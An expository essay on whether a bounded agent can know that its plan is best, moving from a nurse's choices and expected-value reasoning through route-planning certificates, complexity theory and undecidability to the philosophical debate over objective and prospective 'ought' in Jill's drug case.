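# Can an agent know that its own values are being served as well as they could be?

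## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

An agent with values can ask whether what it is doing serves them as well as anything else it could do. The question is hard because every real agent is a bounded agent, one with limited time, information and reasoning power. G. E. Moore held that "we can never be sure" of having found the act that produces the greatest possible value, in the chapter *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Half a century later, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people facing a choice of any complexity do, or could do, the calculations needed to pick the best act.

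A nurse wants above all to save lives. She works in a district where many mothers and newborns die around the time of birth, and she spends her weeks travelling between clinics to train the staff in safe delivery, which means clean hands, blood pressure checks, and a dose of oxytocin straight after the birth to prevent heavy bleeding. This is her plan, where a plan is any course of action, from a single act to a way of spending years. She could instead work shifts on a delivery ward, raise money for an ambulance, or move to another district and fight a disease there. Is training clinic staff the best she could do, by her own values?

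In *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017) tested work much like hers. Nurses coached birth attendants at 60 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh over eight months, while 60 matched facilities carried on as before. Two months in, attendants at the coached facilities performed 73% of the essential practices that observers checked, against 42% at the others. But across some 157,000 births, the share in which the baby died, or the mother died or was seriously harmed, within a week was 15.1% with coaching and 15.3% without, a difference well within chance. A coach there would have watched the staff get better at their work and had good reason to feel that she was saving lives. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, a Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described how people make hard decisions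 manageable by replacing a large, abstract goal with a tangible subgoal whose achievement they can observe. Good clinic practice is such a subgoal, and the coaching improved it without measurably reducing deaths and serious harm.

### Three meanings of "best"

The nurse's question has at least three readings, and the same plan can pass under one and fail under another.

A plan is *best in fact* if no available plan would actually turn out better by the agent's values. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, describes a driver approaching a familiar junction late at night, hurrying home to send an email that could save many people a lot of money. Other cars are rare there, but a crash at high speed would probably kill someone. Suppose that no car is coming, though the driver cannot know it. Speeding through is then best in fact, since the email goes out sooner and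 nobody gets hurt. Given what the driver can know, stopping may still be the better choice, because even a small chance of a death can outweigh the benefit of sending the email sooner. Mason calls the act that is best given what the agent can know "prospectively best".

A plan is *best in expectation* if no available plan has a higher probability-weighted value on the agent's evidence. This is the usual way of making "prospectively best" exact, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the rule as a slogan: choose the act with the highest expected utility, utility being a number for how much the agent values an outcome. In symbols close to those of Simon's earlier paper, the expected value of a plan *a* is

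$$EV(a) = \sum_{s} P_a(s)\,V(s)$$

where *s* runs over the outcomes that might follow, *V(s)* is the value of an outcome to the agent, and *P_a(s)* is the probability of that outcome if the agent chooses *a*.

Let the nurse measure value in lives saved over one year, and let her compare two plans, with invented numbers. Training saves ten lives if the clinics take up the new practices well enough, and none if they do not. Her evidence puts the chance of success at 0.6. Working on the ward saves four lives for certain. Then

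$$EV(\text{training}) = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6, \qquad EV(\text{ward}) = 4.$$

Training is best in expectation. If the clinics don't adopt the practices, the ward would have been best in fact, by four lives, even though the nurse made no mistake in weighing her evidence.

Coaching in Uttar Pradesh may have been a bet of this kind. Each practice on the checklist had its own evidence of benefit, as Semrau and colleagues insist. A later analysis, *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, covered 3,274 births that observers had watched during the trial. Each additional practice performed was associated with about 18% lower odds of the baby's death. This is a correlation, and attendants who do more things right may also work in better clinics. A nurse with this evidence could reasonably expect coaching to save lives, but in the trial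 it made no measurable difference.

The same plan can also have different results in different places. Kamala, Ersdal and Moshiro (2025), in *Outcomes of a Program to Reduce Birth-Related Mortality in Tanzania*, report on a programme built around regular on-site training at 30 facilities. Overall, deaths of babies during labour or in their first day fell from 15.3 to 12.5 per 1,000 births. The regional figures in 2 Minute Medicine's *Safer Births Bundle of Care reduces perinatal mortality in Tanzania* vary widely, with no change in Tabora and a 49% rise in Mwanza. A nurse in Mwanza and a nurse in a region where deaths fell could have started with the same evidence, and so the same expected values. The rise in Mwanza does not show that training did harm there, because deaths might have risen anyway, or staff might have begun to record deaths they used to miss. To judge whether training was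 in fact the best plan, one would have to know what would have happened under every other plan, including no training.

Besides expected value, Simon sets out another way to deal with uncertainty, the max-min rule, which picks the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. It would send the nurse to the ward, since saving four lives is better than saving none. Mason allows that such a rule may sometimes suit morality better than expected value, for instance when the risks fall mostly on one person or group.

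The beliefs, probabilities and values in the formula could be those the agent actually has or, as Mason points out, those it would be reasonable for her to have. The nurse is asking about her own values, so the formula should use those, even if a wiser person would hold others. But the probabilities should be the ones her evidence supports. If wishful thinking leads her to put the chance of success at 0.9 when her evidence supports 0.6, the formula should use 0.6. Otherwise, enough wishful thinking could make any plan best in expectation.

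An agent can do what is best in expectation without foreseeing the future, but it still has to calculate which act that is. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian note that this calculation takes time, so no agent can maximize expected utility at every instant except in trivial settings. They therefore judge the program that produces the decisions. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if it runs the decision program that does best in its environment among those its hardware can run. For a person, the program is a way of making decisions, and the hardware is a brain with limited time.

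Suppose that districts come in two equally common kinds. The chance that clinics take up the practices is 0.9 in receptive districts and 0.3 in resistant ones, which averages to the 0.6 from before. The nurse already has local records that would show which kind of district she is in, but going through them would take four months. If she starts training at once, she saves six lives a year on average. If she studies the records first, she then trains in a receptive district, saving nine lives a year, or works on the ward in a resistant one, saving four. That averages 6.5 lives a year, but only two thirds of the year is left, so she saves about 4.3. If these are the only two procedures she can run, training at once is bounded-optimal.

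Suppose she is in a resistant district. The records in the cupboard are evidence she has, and on that evidence training would save three lives on average and the ward four. She is using the best procedure available to her, but it has given her a plan that is not best in expectation. The plan might still turn out to be best, because there is a 0.3 chance that the clinics take up the practices and ten people live. Whether her procedure is best also depends on how long it takes to study the records. If she could get through them in two weeks, studying first would save about 6.25 lives a year on average and would be the better procedure.

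Philosophers disagree about which standard fixes what a person ought to do, but the nurse can ask her question under any of the three.

### Being on the best plan, and knowing it

Training could be the best plan under all three standards while the nurse has no idea that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a coin that someone flips and never looks at. It may be true that the coin landed heads even though nobody has any way to tell. Whether a plan is best likewise depends on how things are.

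Being confident of something is different from knowing it. Late in a match, the home team is so far behind that many spectators feel sure it will lose, but it comes back and wins. Some people would say afterwards that the spectators "knew" the team would lose. Most philosophers treat that as exaggeration, because nobody can know what is false. A true belief can also fall short of knowledge. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, William believes, on no particular basis, that a coin will land tails. It does, but his belief was a lucky guess rather than knowledge.

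William lacked support for his belief. So the nurse knows that training is best only if she believes it, it is true, and she believes it on adequate grounds. She doesn't need a proof, or even to have argued the point through, just as most people know that five plus five is ten without ever having defended it. But her belief must actually rest on those grounds. If she has good data on training in her drawer but has never read them, and believes training is best out of loyalty to a former teacher, she doesn't know that it is.

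Nearly all philosophers now accept that a true belief held on adequate grounds can fall short of knowledge. In an example from about 770 CE, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara describes travellers who mistake a mirage for water, hurry towards it and, by luck, find real water under a rock at that spot. The nurse would be lucky in the same way if a clerk mistakenly gave her another clinic's figures, which showed deaths falling, and deaths at her own clinic had in fact fallen too. Such accidents are rare, though, and her main difficulty is getting adequate grounds at all.

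How much those grounds must cover depends on the standard. To know that training is best in fact, she needs grounds for a belief about how every available plan would turn out. To know that it is best in expectation, she needs to be right about what her evidence supports, and a bad year alone does not prove her wrong. To know that she is bounded-optimal, she needs to know how well her way of deciding would do compared with the others she could use, across all the situations she might meet.

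### What she would have to know

Moore's list of what it takes to show that an act is the best possible is forbidding. One must know all the effects of the act "throughout an infinite future", the value of the act and of each effect, and the same for every alternative, and then compare the totals. The classical model of rational choice, as Simon describes it, calls for much the same. For the nurse these demands come down to four things:

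1. Her options. These include plans that have never crossed her mind. Moore separates an act that is possible from an act of which it is possible to think, and points out that we say a person *might have done* something that did not occur to them. Simon likewise distinguishes the set of alternatives open to an agent from the smaller set it considers. If an ambulance would save more lives than training, training is not best, whether or not she ever thought of an ambulance.
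2. Their consequences, or at least how probable the various consequences are. It took a trial with some 157,000 births to measure what coaching did in one Indian state, and that trial compared coaching only with leaving things as they were.
3. Her values. "Above all to save lives" leaves a good deal open. She may not know how she would weigh a newborn's life against a mother's, or a death prevented this year against two prevented in ten years' time. Some values become clear only with experience: an organism, in Simon's example, does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some.
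4. The soundness of her own reasoning. Even with the other three in hand, she has to put them together without a slip, and the mind with which she would check the result is the one that produced it.

Simon responded to demands like these by no longer requiring the best option. To *satisfice* is to take the first option that meets a set standard. A man selling his house, for example, might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon argues that searching for exactly as long as it is worthwhile would require the seller to estimate the effort and benefit of further search, in a situation already too complex for him to work out the best choice. A satisficer only has to tell good enough from not good enough, which can be much easier. In two middle-game chess positions, where sixteen moves might allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations, Simon had to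 examine fewer than 100 by looking for a good move instead of the best one. The standard tends to rise when good options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce. If the nurse asks for a plan with an expected value of at least five lives a year, training meets the standard with six and she can stop looking. Once an option meets the standard, Simon writes, "it is not necessary to determine whether there exists an alternative plan" that would do better. She then has a reason to stop asking whether training is best, but no evidence that it is. In *Satisficing*, a review of more than 60 years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing under risk, where the agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but can be highly effective under uncertainty, where the agent does not. Without the invented numbers,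 the nurse is choosing under uncertainty.

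## Why it is harder to confirm that a plan is best than to show that it is not

"Training is not the best plan" means that some available plan is better. "Training is the best plan" means that no available plan is better, which is a statement about all of them. If *a* is the agent's plan and *V(b)* is the value of any plan *b*, then

$$\text{not best:}\quad \exists b\;\, V(b) > V(a) \qquad\qquad \text{best:}\quad \forall b\;\, V(b) \le V(a).$$

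A single better plan is enough to prove that a plan is not best. If a colleague shows the nurse that an ambulance would save eight lives a year where training saves six, and the figures are right, then training is not the best plan. A better plan like this is called a *witness*. Proving that training is best is harder, because even if it beats a thousand other plans, the next one might be better. The nurse has to check every plan or find a *certificate*, a short, checkable argument that no plan is better.

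Confirming that a plan is best would be hard even for an agent who knew all the relevant facts. A driver planning a route with a map, for example, can know every road and its length but still has to work out which route is best.

### Sixty round trips

A driver has to visit six towns and return to the start by the shortest route. Three of the towns are in the north and three are in the south. Two towns in the same group are 1 unit apart, and two towns in different groups are 10 units apart. From a fixed starting town, the driver can visit the other five in 120 orders. Each trip is the same length in reverse, so there are 60 different round trips. For *n* towns there are (*n* − 1)!/2. With 20 towns that is about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>, and a computer checking a billion trips a second would need almost two years to check them all. With 30 towns it would need more than a hundred trillion years.

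Say the driver visits two northern towns, a southern one, the last northern one and then the other two southern ones. This trip crosses between the groups four times and totals 4 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 42. Visiting all the northern towns before the southern ones takes two crossings and totals 24. This second trip is a witness that the first is not the best, and the driver can check it by adding up six numbers.

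Is 24 the lowest possible cost? With six towns the driver can simply look: 18 of the trips cost 24, 36 cost 42 and 6 cost 60. With many more towns that is hopeless, and the driver has to prove a limit that no trip can beat. One way starts from the fact that a round trip uses two roads at every town, one to arrive and one to leave. The two shortest roads at each town have length 1, so they add up to 2, and over six towns that makes 12. Every road has two ends, so this sum counts each road twice. Halving it gives

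$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(6 \times 2) = 6.$$

No trip can cost less than 6. The driver's trip costs 24, so for all this argument shows, it could be 18 too long.

Trying out more trips would not raise the limit, and the trip was never at fault. The cheapest way to give every town two roads is to draw two separate triangles, one in the north and one in the south. They cost 6 together, but they are not a round trip. Anyone who starts in the north has to get to the south and come back, so every round trip crosses between the groups at least twice. Of its six roads, at least two cost 10 and the others cost at least 1:

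$$L' = 2 \times 10 + 4 \times 1 = 24.$$

The trip meets this limit, so it is the best. The argument is a certificate that covers all 60 trips without listing any of them. It works just as well for two groups of ten towns, where it gives a limit of 38 and the driver avoids making 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> comparisons.

Programs that solve route problems exactly use the same idea in a general form: however the towns are split into two groups, a round trip has to cross between the groups at least twice. One split was enough for the six towns, but few maps divide so neatly. In *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, Vercesi and Buchanan (2026) constructed maps on which the number of splits needed grows exponentially with the number of towns. If the program uses fewer, the shortest solution it finds is still a set of separate loops, shorter than any real round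 trip. On one family of these maps, where a direct road is never longer than a detour, the number needed doubles with roughly every three towns added. No short proof that a trip is the shortest can therefore be built for these maps from crossing rules alone, though some other kind of argument might still settle them quickly.

### Short proofs of "yes" and short proofs of "no"

Complexity theory, which studies how much time and space problems require, gives an exact form to the question of whether a short proof that a plan is best always exists, even if it is hard to find. *P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly. "Quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. *NP* is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Is there a cheaper trip than this one?"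 belongs to NP because the cheaper trip is itself the proof. *coNP* is the class of questions for which every "no" has such a proof. "Is this trip the cheapest?" belongs to coNP because a cheaper trip proves that the answer is no.

Christos Papadimitriou and Kenneth Steiglitz proved that deciding whether a given trip can be improved is *NP-complete*. This means that the question is in NP and that a computer can quickly translate every other question in NP into it, so in the worst case it is as hard as any of them. The result holds even for trips that are nearly optimal. Suppose a driver has a map of *n* towns on which every road costs 1 or 2, and a one-way route through all the towns that uses only roads of cost 1. The road back to the start costs 2, so the round trip costs *n* + 1, which is at most one unit more than necessary. Only a round trip made up entirely of roads of cost 1 would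 be better, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete even when the one-way route is given.

Suppose that every best trip had a short certificate, meaning a short proof that it could not be improved. Every question in NP translates into the question of whether a trip can be improved, so every "no" to a question in NP would have a short proof too, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, some best trips have no short certificate, whatever rules an agent uses to check certificates. This conclusion is about the worst cases, and plenty of maps are as easy as the one with two groups.

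An agent who wants only an answer, without a proof, faces the same obstacle. In *0/1–Integer Programming*, Schulz, Weismantel and Ziegler (1995) studied problems made up of many yes-or-no choices, each with a fixed value, such as which roads to use. They showed that a fast method for finding an improvement to a solution, or correctly reporting that there is none, would yield a fast method for finding the best solution. For NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP, neither fast method can exist unless P = NP.

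Having the best plan today also doesn't help much in finding the best plan tomorrow. Orlin, Punnen and Schulz, in *Integer Programming*, considered an agent who already has the best solution when a single cost goes up by one unit. If the original problem was NP-hard, finding the new best solution is NP-hard too.

### What the refutation of October 2026 changed

NP-completeness does not establish how long the hard cases must take, so researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves three variables. According to the hypothesis, there is some number *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps.

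One counterexample is enough to disprove a claim about every algorithm, and in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published one. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. An internal Claude model found the algorithm's core with no human input, and the result has a machine-checked proof.

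Claims that rested on the hypothesis have therefore lost their support, such as the claim that it takes exponential time to find the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to one another. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that such claims may still be true. Both new algorithms count the solutions to a 3-SAT problem, so a full record of a run that ends in zero proves that there are none. For very large problems, that record is shorter than exponential but still far too long to be considered a short proof.

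OpenAI's algorithm does not make the driver's problem easier. Fortnow notes that the best algorithms for route planning still take roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, because translating a route problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables for the new algorithm to help. Even for 3-SAT, the gain is theoretical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. The hypothesis was also never needed to show that deciding whether a trip can be improved is NP-complete, or that short certificates for every case would make NP equal coNP.

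Fortnow confirmed in November that P versus NP remains open (*Another Step Towards Optiland*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Later that month, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had regarded as a "warmup" for it since the late 1970s.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis stood for 27 years before it fell, which is a warning against taking "nobody has found anything better" as proof. Gasarch's reasons to believe that P ≠ NP include the many people who have tried and failed to solve such problems quickly, though he adds that this "is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting" (*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

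A failed search is stronger evidence that no better plan exists if the search was likely to find one. If the nurse thinks there is an even chance that a better plan exists, and her search would find it nine times in ten, then finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9%. If her search would find it only one time in five, the chance is still about 44%.

Sometimes people do prove that a method is the best possible. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*<sup>ω</sup> steps, and mathematicians have long tried to find the smallest possible ω. Gasarch tells the recent history in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). In August 2026 Google DeepMind showed that ω could be below 2.37117, and in October OpenAI showed that it could be as low as 2.25. Gasarch would have taken a month or so without further progress as a sign that 2.25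 might be the best possible, but had never considered that anyone might prove it. In November OpenAI proved it for methods built from ordinary arithmetic steps.

### Plans that no small change improves

An agent that can't examine every plan can still examine those that differ from its own by one small change. If none of them is better, its plan is a *local optimum*, but it may still be far from the best.

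Now the driver has eight towns to visit, four in the north and four in the south, with the same distances as before. The driver visits two northern towns, two southern ones, the other two northern ones and the other two southern ones. This route has four crossings and a total length of 44. The driver then tries swapping each pair of consecutive stops. Swapping two towns in the same group leaves the length at 44, and swapping a northern town with a southern one adds two crossings and raises it to 62. No swap shortens the route, but visiting all the northern towns and then all the southern ones would reduce the length to 26. A driver who also tried reversing a stretch of the route would find this shorter route in one move, by reversing the middle four stops. Whether a plan is a local optimum therefore depends on which changes the agent counts as small.

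The nurse can get stuck in the same way. An ambulance and a driver are each useless without the other, so if she considers adding them one at a time, she will reject both.

For some problems, there is a set of small changes such that any plan none of them can improve is the best plan overall. Orlin and colleagues call the set of neighbouring plans that these changes produce "exact". If an exact set is also small enough to search quickly, an agent can confirm that a plan is best by checking only its neighbours. Route planning in general has no exact set that can be searched quickly unless P = NP, because searching it would quickly answer the NP-complete question of whether a trip can be improved.

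### Plans with no fixed end

The driver's trips all do the same job, but the nurse's plans can differ in scope. Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that this usually leaves no best plan. Training may be better than working on the ward. But working on the ward and raising money for an ambulance at weekends may be better than training alone, and training with the same fundraising may be better still. Almost any plan is worse than some other plan with a useful extra added. A plan for the agent's entire remaining existence would leave no room for extras, but no real agent could write one. An agent that took account of just 300 yes-or-no features of its situation would have to decide what to do in 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, different situations.

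The nurse can avoid the regress by comparing plans that each account for all her time over the same year, because the hours for fundraising then have to come from something else. She still has a vast number of plans to compare, since what she does in June can depend on what happened in May.

A certificate can be very short even when the number of plans is vast, as in one of Pollock's own examples. There are 300 blocks on a table and a button for each. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the matching block, and each block removed earns $100. Each block has an even chance of being greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only one time in ten. The agent gets 300 chances to push a button, and between pushes it can pay $1 to see which blocks are left, though not which are greasy. Pollock counts more than 10<sup>744</sup> states of knowledge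 the agent might reach. Yet everyone he asked quickly found the best plan, which is to push each button once and never look.

It is easy to confirm that pushing each button once is the best plan. The first push on a block works with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it earns $55 − $2 = $53 on average. A second push on the same block earns less, because by then the block is either gone or greasy. No plan can therefore average more than 300 × $53 = $15,900, and pushing each button once reaches that average.

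The agent in this example knows that it has exactly 300 pushes. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon studied planning with no limit on the number of steps. Their agent knows how likely each action is to change its situation in each way, but it cannot fully observe what situation it is in. They proved that the question of whether any plan has a chance of reaching the goal above a given figure, say 50%, is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

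In this setting, an agent can list the possible plans from the shortest up and work out each one's chance of success. If some plan does better than 50%, the agent will eventually find it. If none does, the search never ends and the agent never finds out. No method can settle every case, because whether such a plan exists is undecidable. Now suppose the agent can also choose, at the start, a coin toss that reaches the goal with a chance of exactly 50%. The coin toss is its best plan only if no other plan does better than 50%, so whether it is best is also undecidable.

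Allowing longer certificates would not help, because no system of checkable certificates, whatever their length, can cover every case in which the coin toss is best. If one did, the agent could alternate between checking plans and checking certificates, and it would eventually find either a better plan or a valid certificate. That procedure would be an algorithm for the undecidable question, which is impossible. Unlike the argument about NP and coNP, this one depends on no unproved assumption.

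Many particular problems of this kind are still solvable. If the agent stops after a fixed number of steps, or weights each step a fixed fraction less than the one before, it can compute a plan as close to the best as it likes.

### How far from the best a plan can be

An agent with no certificate can often still prove some limit on how good any plan could be. The distance between that limit and the value of its own plan is the *optimality gap*. For a trip *a* with cost *C(a)*, a proven lower limit *L* and an unknown lowest cost *C\**,

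$$C(a) - L \;=\; \big[\,C(a) - C^{*}\,\big] \;+\; \big[\,C^{*} - L\,\big].$$

The first bracket is how much more the trip costs than the best trip, and the second is how far the limit falls below the best trip's cost. The agent knows only their sum. In the six-town example, where the best trip costs 24, the gap is 18 both for that trip under the limit of 6 and for the trip costing 42 under the limit of 24. The weak limit accounts for the whole gap in the first case, and the bad trip does in the second. An agent can narrow the gap by finding a better plan or a better argument, but it can't tell from the gap's size which to look for.

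Some lower limits on the length of a trip are easy to compute. Removing one road from any round trip leaves roads that still connect all the towns, so no round trip can be shorter than the shortest network that connects them. A computer can find that network quickly even on a large map. For the six towns, it has four roads of length 1 and one of length 10, for a total of 14. Driving along every road of the network once in each direction visits every town and gives a trip of length 28. Skipping towns already visited doesn't make the trip longer, as long as a direct road is never longer than a detour. On any map of that kind, the driver can therefore quickly find a trip at most twice as long as the shortest one.

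Where direct roads can be longer than detours, there may be no efficient way to get even a guarantee like this, because finding a trip within any fixed percentage of the best one is NP-hard. Orlin and colleagues show that this is still NP-hard for a driver who already had such a trip before one road became a unit longer.

Finding an exact answer can take far longer than finding a close estimate. On the maps that Vercesi and Buchanan constructed in the plane, a solver that allows fractions of roads gets a lower bound very close to the length of the best trip. But Concorde, a program that solves route problems exactly, takes exponentially longer to finish as the maps grow.

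The nurse can use limits too. Suppose that better care could prevent 40 deaths around birth in her district each year, and that she expects training to prevent six of them. No plan for preventing these deaths can save more than 40 lives, so training is at most 34 short of the best such plan. If a quarter of the deaths occur at clinics she can reach, no plan that works through those clinics can save more than ten, and training is at most four short of the best of those plans. The limit of ten doesn't apply to an ambulance that serves the rest of the district, but the limit of 40 does. The limit of 40 also applies to ways of preventing these deaths that she hasn't thought of, though not to moving away and fighting a disease somewhere else.

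## When it is right to keep a plan known not to be the best

An agent can be certain that its plan is not the best and still be right to keep it. The standard example comes from the philosophers Donald Regan and Frank Jackson. Holly Smith's *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (2011) quotes Michael Zimmerman's version of it.

Jill, a doctor, has a patient called John with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She has three drugs. Drug B is certain to cure him partially. Of drugs A and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and her evidence gives each an even chance of being the cure. If she gives him nothing, his condition will become incurable. Zimmerman assigns a value of 50 to a complete cure, 40 to a partial cure, 0 to permanent illness and −100 to death. Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, sets the case out as two equally likely situations:

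| | A cures, C kills | C cures, A kills | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Drug B is best in expectation, and according to Smith, virtually everyone agrees that a conscientious doctor would give it. Jill knows from the start that in either situation one of the other drugs would do better by 10, but she should still give B. With these values, giving A would be the better choice only if she were more than 14/15 (about 93%) sure that it was the cure.

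### What Jill would gain by knowing more

Suppose a colleague truthfully tells Jill that B is not the best drug. She already knew this, because B is second best in both situations, so she will still give it. If the colleague told her instead that A is not the best drug, she would learn that C is the cure and could give it to John.

The *value of information* is how much better an agent can expect to do by learning something before it chooses. If *X* is a question and *x* runs over its possible answers, then

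$$VOI(X) = \sum_x P(x)\,\max_a EV(a \mid x)\; -\; \max_a EV(a).$$

The first term is the average value of the choices the agent would make after hearing the answer, and the second is the value of the best choice it can make now. If Jill learns which drug cures, she gets 50 either way instead of 40, so the answer is worth

$$0.5 \times 50 + 0.5 \times 50 - 40 = 10.$$

Jill already knew that B is not the best, so being told this is worth 40 − 40 = 0 to her. It could matter to an agent who did not already know it.

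An unreliable answer can also be worthless. Suppose a test names the right drug with probability *r*. Giving the drug it names has an expected value of 50*r* − 100(1 − *r*) = 150*r* − 100. A test that is right 95% of the time raises Jill's expected value from 40 to 42.5, so it is worth 2.5. A test that is right 90% of the time is worth nothing, because she would give B whatever the result.

The nurse could be in Jill's position partway through a year of training clinic staff. Suppose that training is certain to save six lives a year, and that the district could instead pay for an ambulance or a blood bank. She knows that one of these would save eight lives a year and that the other would fail and lose ten by draining money from the clinics. If she can't tell which is which, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 10 = −1 lives a year, so she should keep training staff even though she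 knows it isn't the best plan. Finding out which of the two would work is worth two lives a year if it takes no time. If she has to stop all other work to find out, she gains over a year only if she finishes within three months, because nine months at eight lives a year saves six, the same as a full year of training.

### The argument from the conscientious person

Philosophers use Jill's case to argue about the word "ought". On the *objective view*, an agent ought to do what is best in fact, so Jill ought to give A if A happens to be the cure. On the *prospective view*, an agent ought to do what is best in expectation, so she ought to give B. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Zimmerman defends the prospective view with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

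1. The "ought" in dispute is the one a morally conscientious person has in mind when she asks what she ought to do.
2. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong.
3. A conscientious person in Jill's position would give B.
4. On the objective view, giving B is wrong, and Jill is in a position to know it.

If all four are true, the objective view is false. The argument depends on the safe drug being an option. If the doctor's only options were to give a drug that might cure or kill, or to do nothing, she would not know which was wrong on the objective view, so she could hold back without knowingly doing wrong.

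Smith thinks there are two "oughts", and that Jill objectively ought to give A but subjectively ought to give B. Zimmerman imagines giving Jill this kind of answer. She would reply that she has to give John one drug, and ask which "ought" she ought to act on.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Spelman (2017), in *Review of "Ignorance and Moral Obligation", by Michael J. Zimmerman*, points out that Zimmerman gives no argument for it, so a defender of the objective view can reject it rather than give up the view. Peter Graham, who holds the objective view, rejects the premise. He argues that some wrongs are more serious than others, and that a conscientious doctor will commit the small wrong of a partial cure to avoid risking the great wrong of killing her patient.

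The first of Smith's two objections is that the premise draws a sharp line between being certain of doing wrong and being almost certain. Suppose Jill is 99.98%, or even 99.998%, sure that the objective view is correct. She should still give B, although she thinks doing so is almost certainly wrong. Zimmerman allows a conscientious person to risk doing wrong, and Smith sees no reason why a risk this close to certainty should be acceptable when certainty is not.

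### The same puzzle one level down

Smith's second objection is that the argument works just as well against the prospective view. Harry is a doctor whose patient, Renee, has a moderately serious tremor. He can do nothing (E), prescribe treatment F or prescribe treatment G. With any of the three, the tremor may disappear, which is worth 10, or continue, which is worth −10. Renee may also lose the use of her right foot under E (−20), her left hand under F (−100) or her right hand under G (−150). The worst possible totals are therefore −30, −110 and −160. Harry knows all of this but cannot estimate any of the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague then tells him only that E does not maximise expected value.

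Smith supplies figures that would make the colleague right. Suppose that without treatment the tremor has a 20% chance of disappearing and Renee has a 90% chance of losing the use of her foot, while F has a 90% chance of curing the tremor and a 1% chance of costing her the hand. Then

$$EV(E) = 0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 10 - 0.9 \times 20 = -24,$$
$$EV(F) = 0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 100 = 7.$$

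Harry never sees these figures. He knows F or G must be better than E in expectation, but he does not know which, and Renee could lose a hand if he chooses wrongly. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would follow the max-min rule and choose E. But if Harry does this, he knowingly does what is wrong on the prospective view, just as Jill knowingly does what is wrong on the objective view.

If Zimmerman's argument refuted the objective view, it would also refute the prospective view and leave the max-min rule as the true account of obligation. Smith calls this "clearly a wild conclusion", since one could repeat the argument with a rule that needs even less information. She concludes that the argument is faulty.

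One can doubt that Harry should choose E, because the colleague's remark is evidence that at least one of the treatments is better than Harry feared. Some doctors might reasonably take it as a reason to try F. Mason's version is less open to this doubt. In it, Jill knows that a more reasonable doctor with the same evidence could work out which drug kills, but she cannot work it out herself.

An example with numbers exactly parallels the original case. Suppose that a proper analysis of Jill's notes would show with 98% certainty whether A or C is the cure, but she has no time to do it. On that evidence, the drug more likely to be the cure has an expected value of 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 100 = 47, and the other has an expected value of 0.02 × 50 − 0.98 × 100 = −97. Jill knows that B, at 40, is not the best choice in expectation on the evidence she has. But she can't tell which drug her notes support,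 so choosing either A or C gives her an even chance of 47 or −97, which averages −25. She should therefore give B. The difference from the original case is that she doesn't know what her own evidence supports, in addition to not knowing what the drugs do.

Whether the puzzle arises depends on which probabilities define "best in expectation". If they are the agent's actual degrees of belief, Mason argues, the colleague has only told Harry what is best given the colleague's information, and plan E can still be best given Harry's own. The puzzle does arise if they are the probabilities a reasonable agent would have in Harry's place. Only the second definition stops wishful thinking from making a plan best, so an agent who wants that protection has to accept that it may not know which plan is best in expectation.

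### Zimmerman's two answers

Zimmerman first answered that you ought to do what is prospectively best "whether you know what that is or not". He had already conceded, in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?* (2006), that there may be no very helpful answer to someone who asks what to do when they don't know what they ought to do. He argued that Jill's case was meant to show that the objective view is false, and that he had never promised its replacement would always be helpful. Smith replies that the prospective view is attractive only because Jill can use it when she can't use the objective view, since nobody would need it if everyone knew everything.

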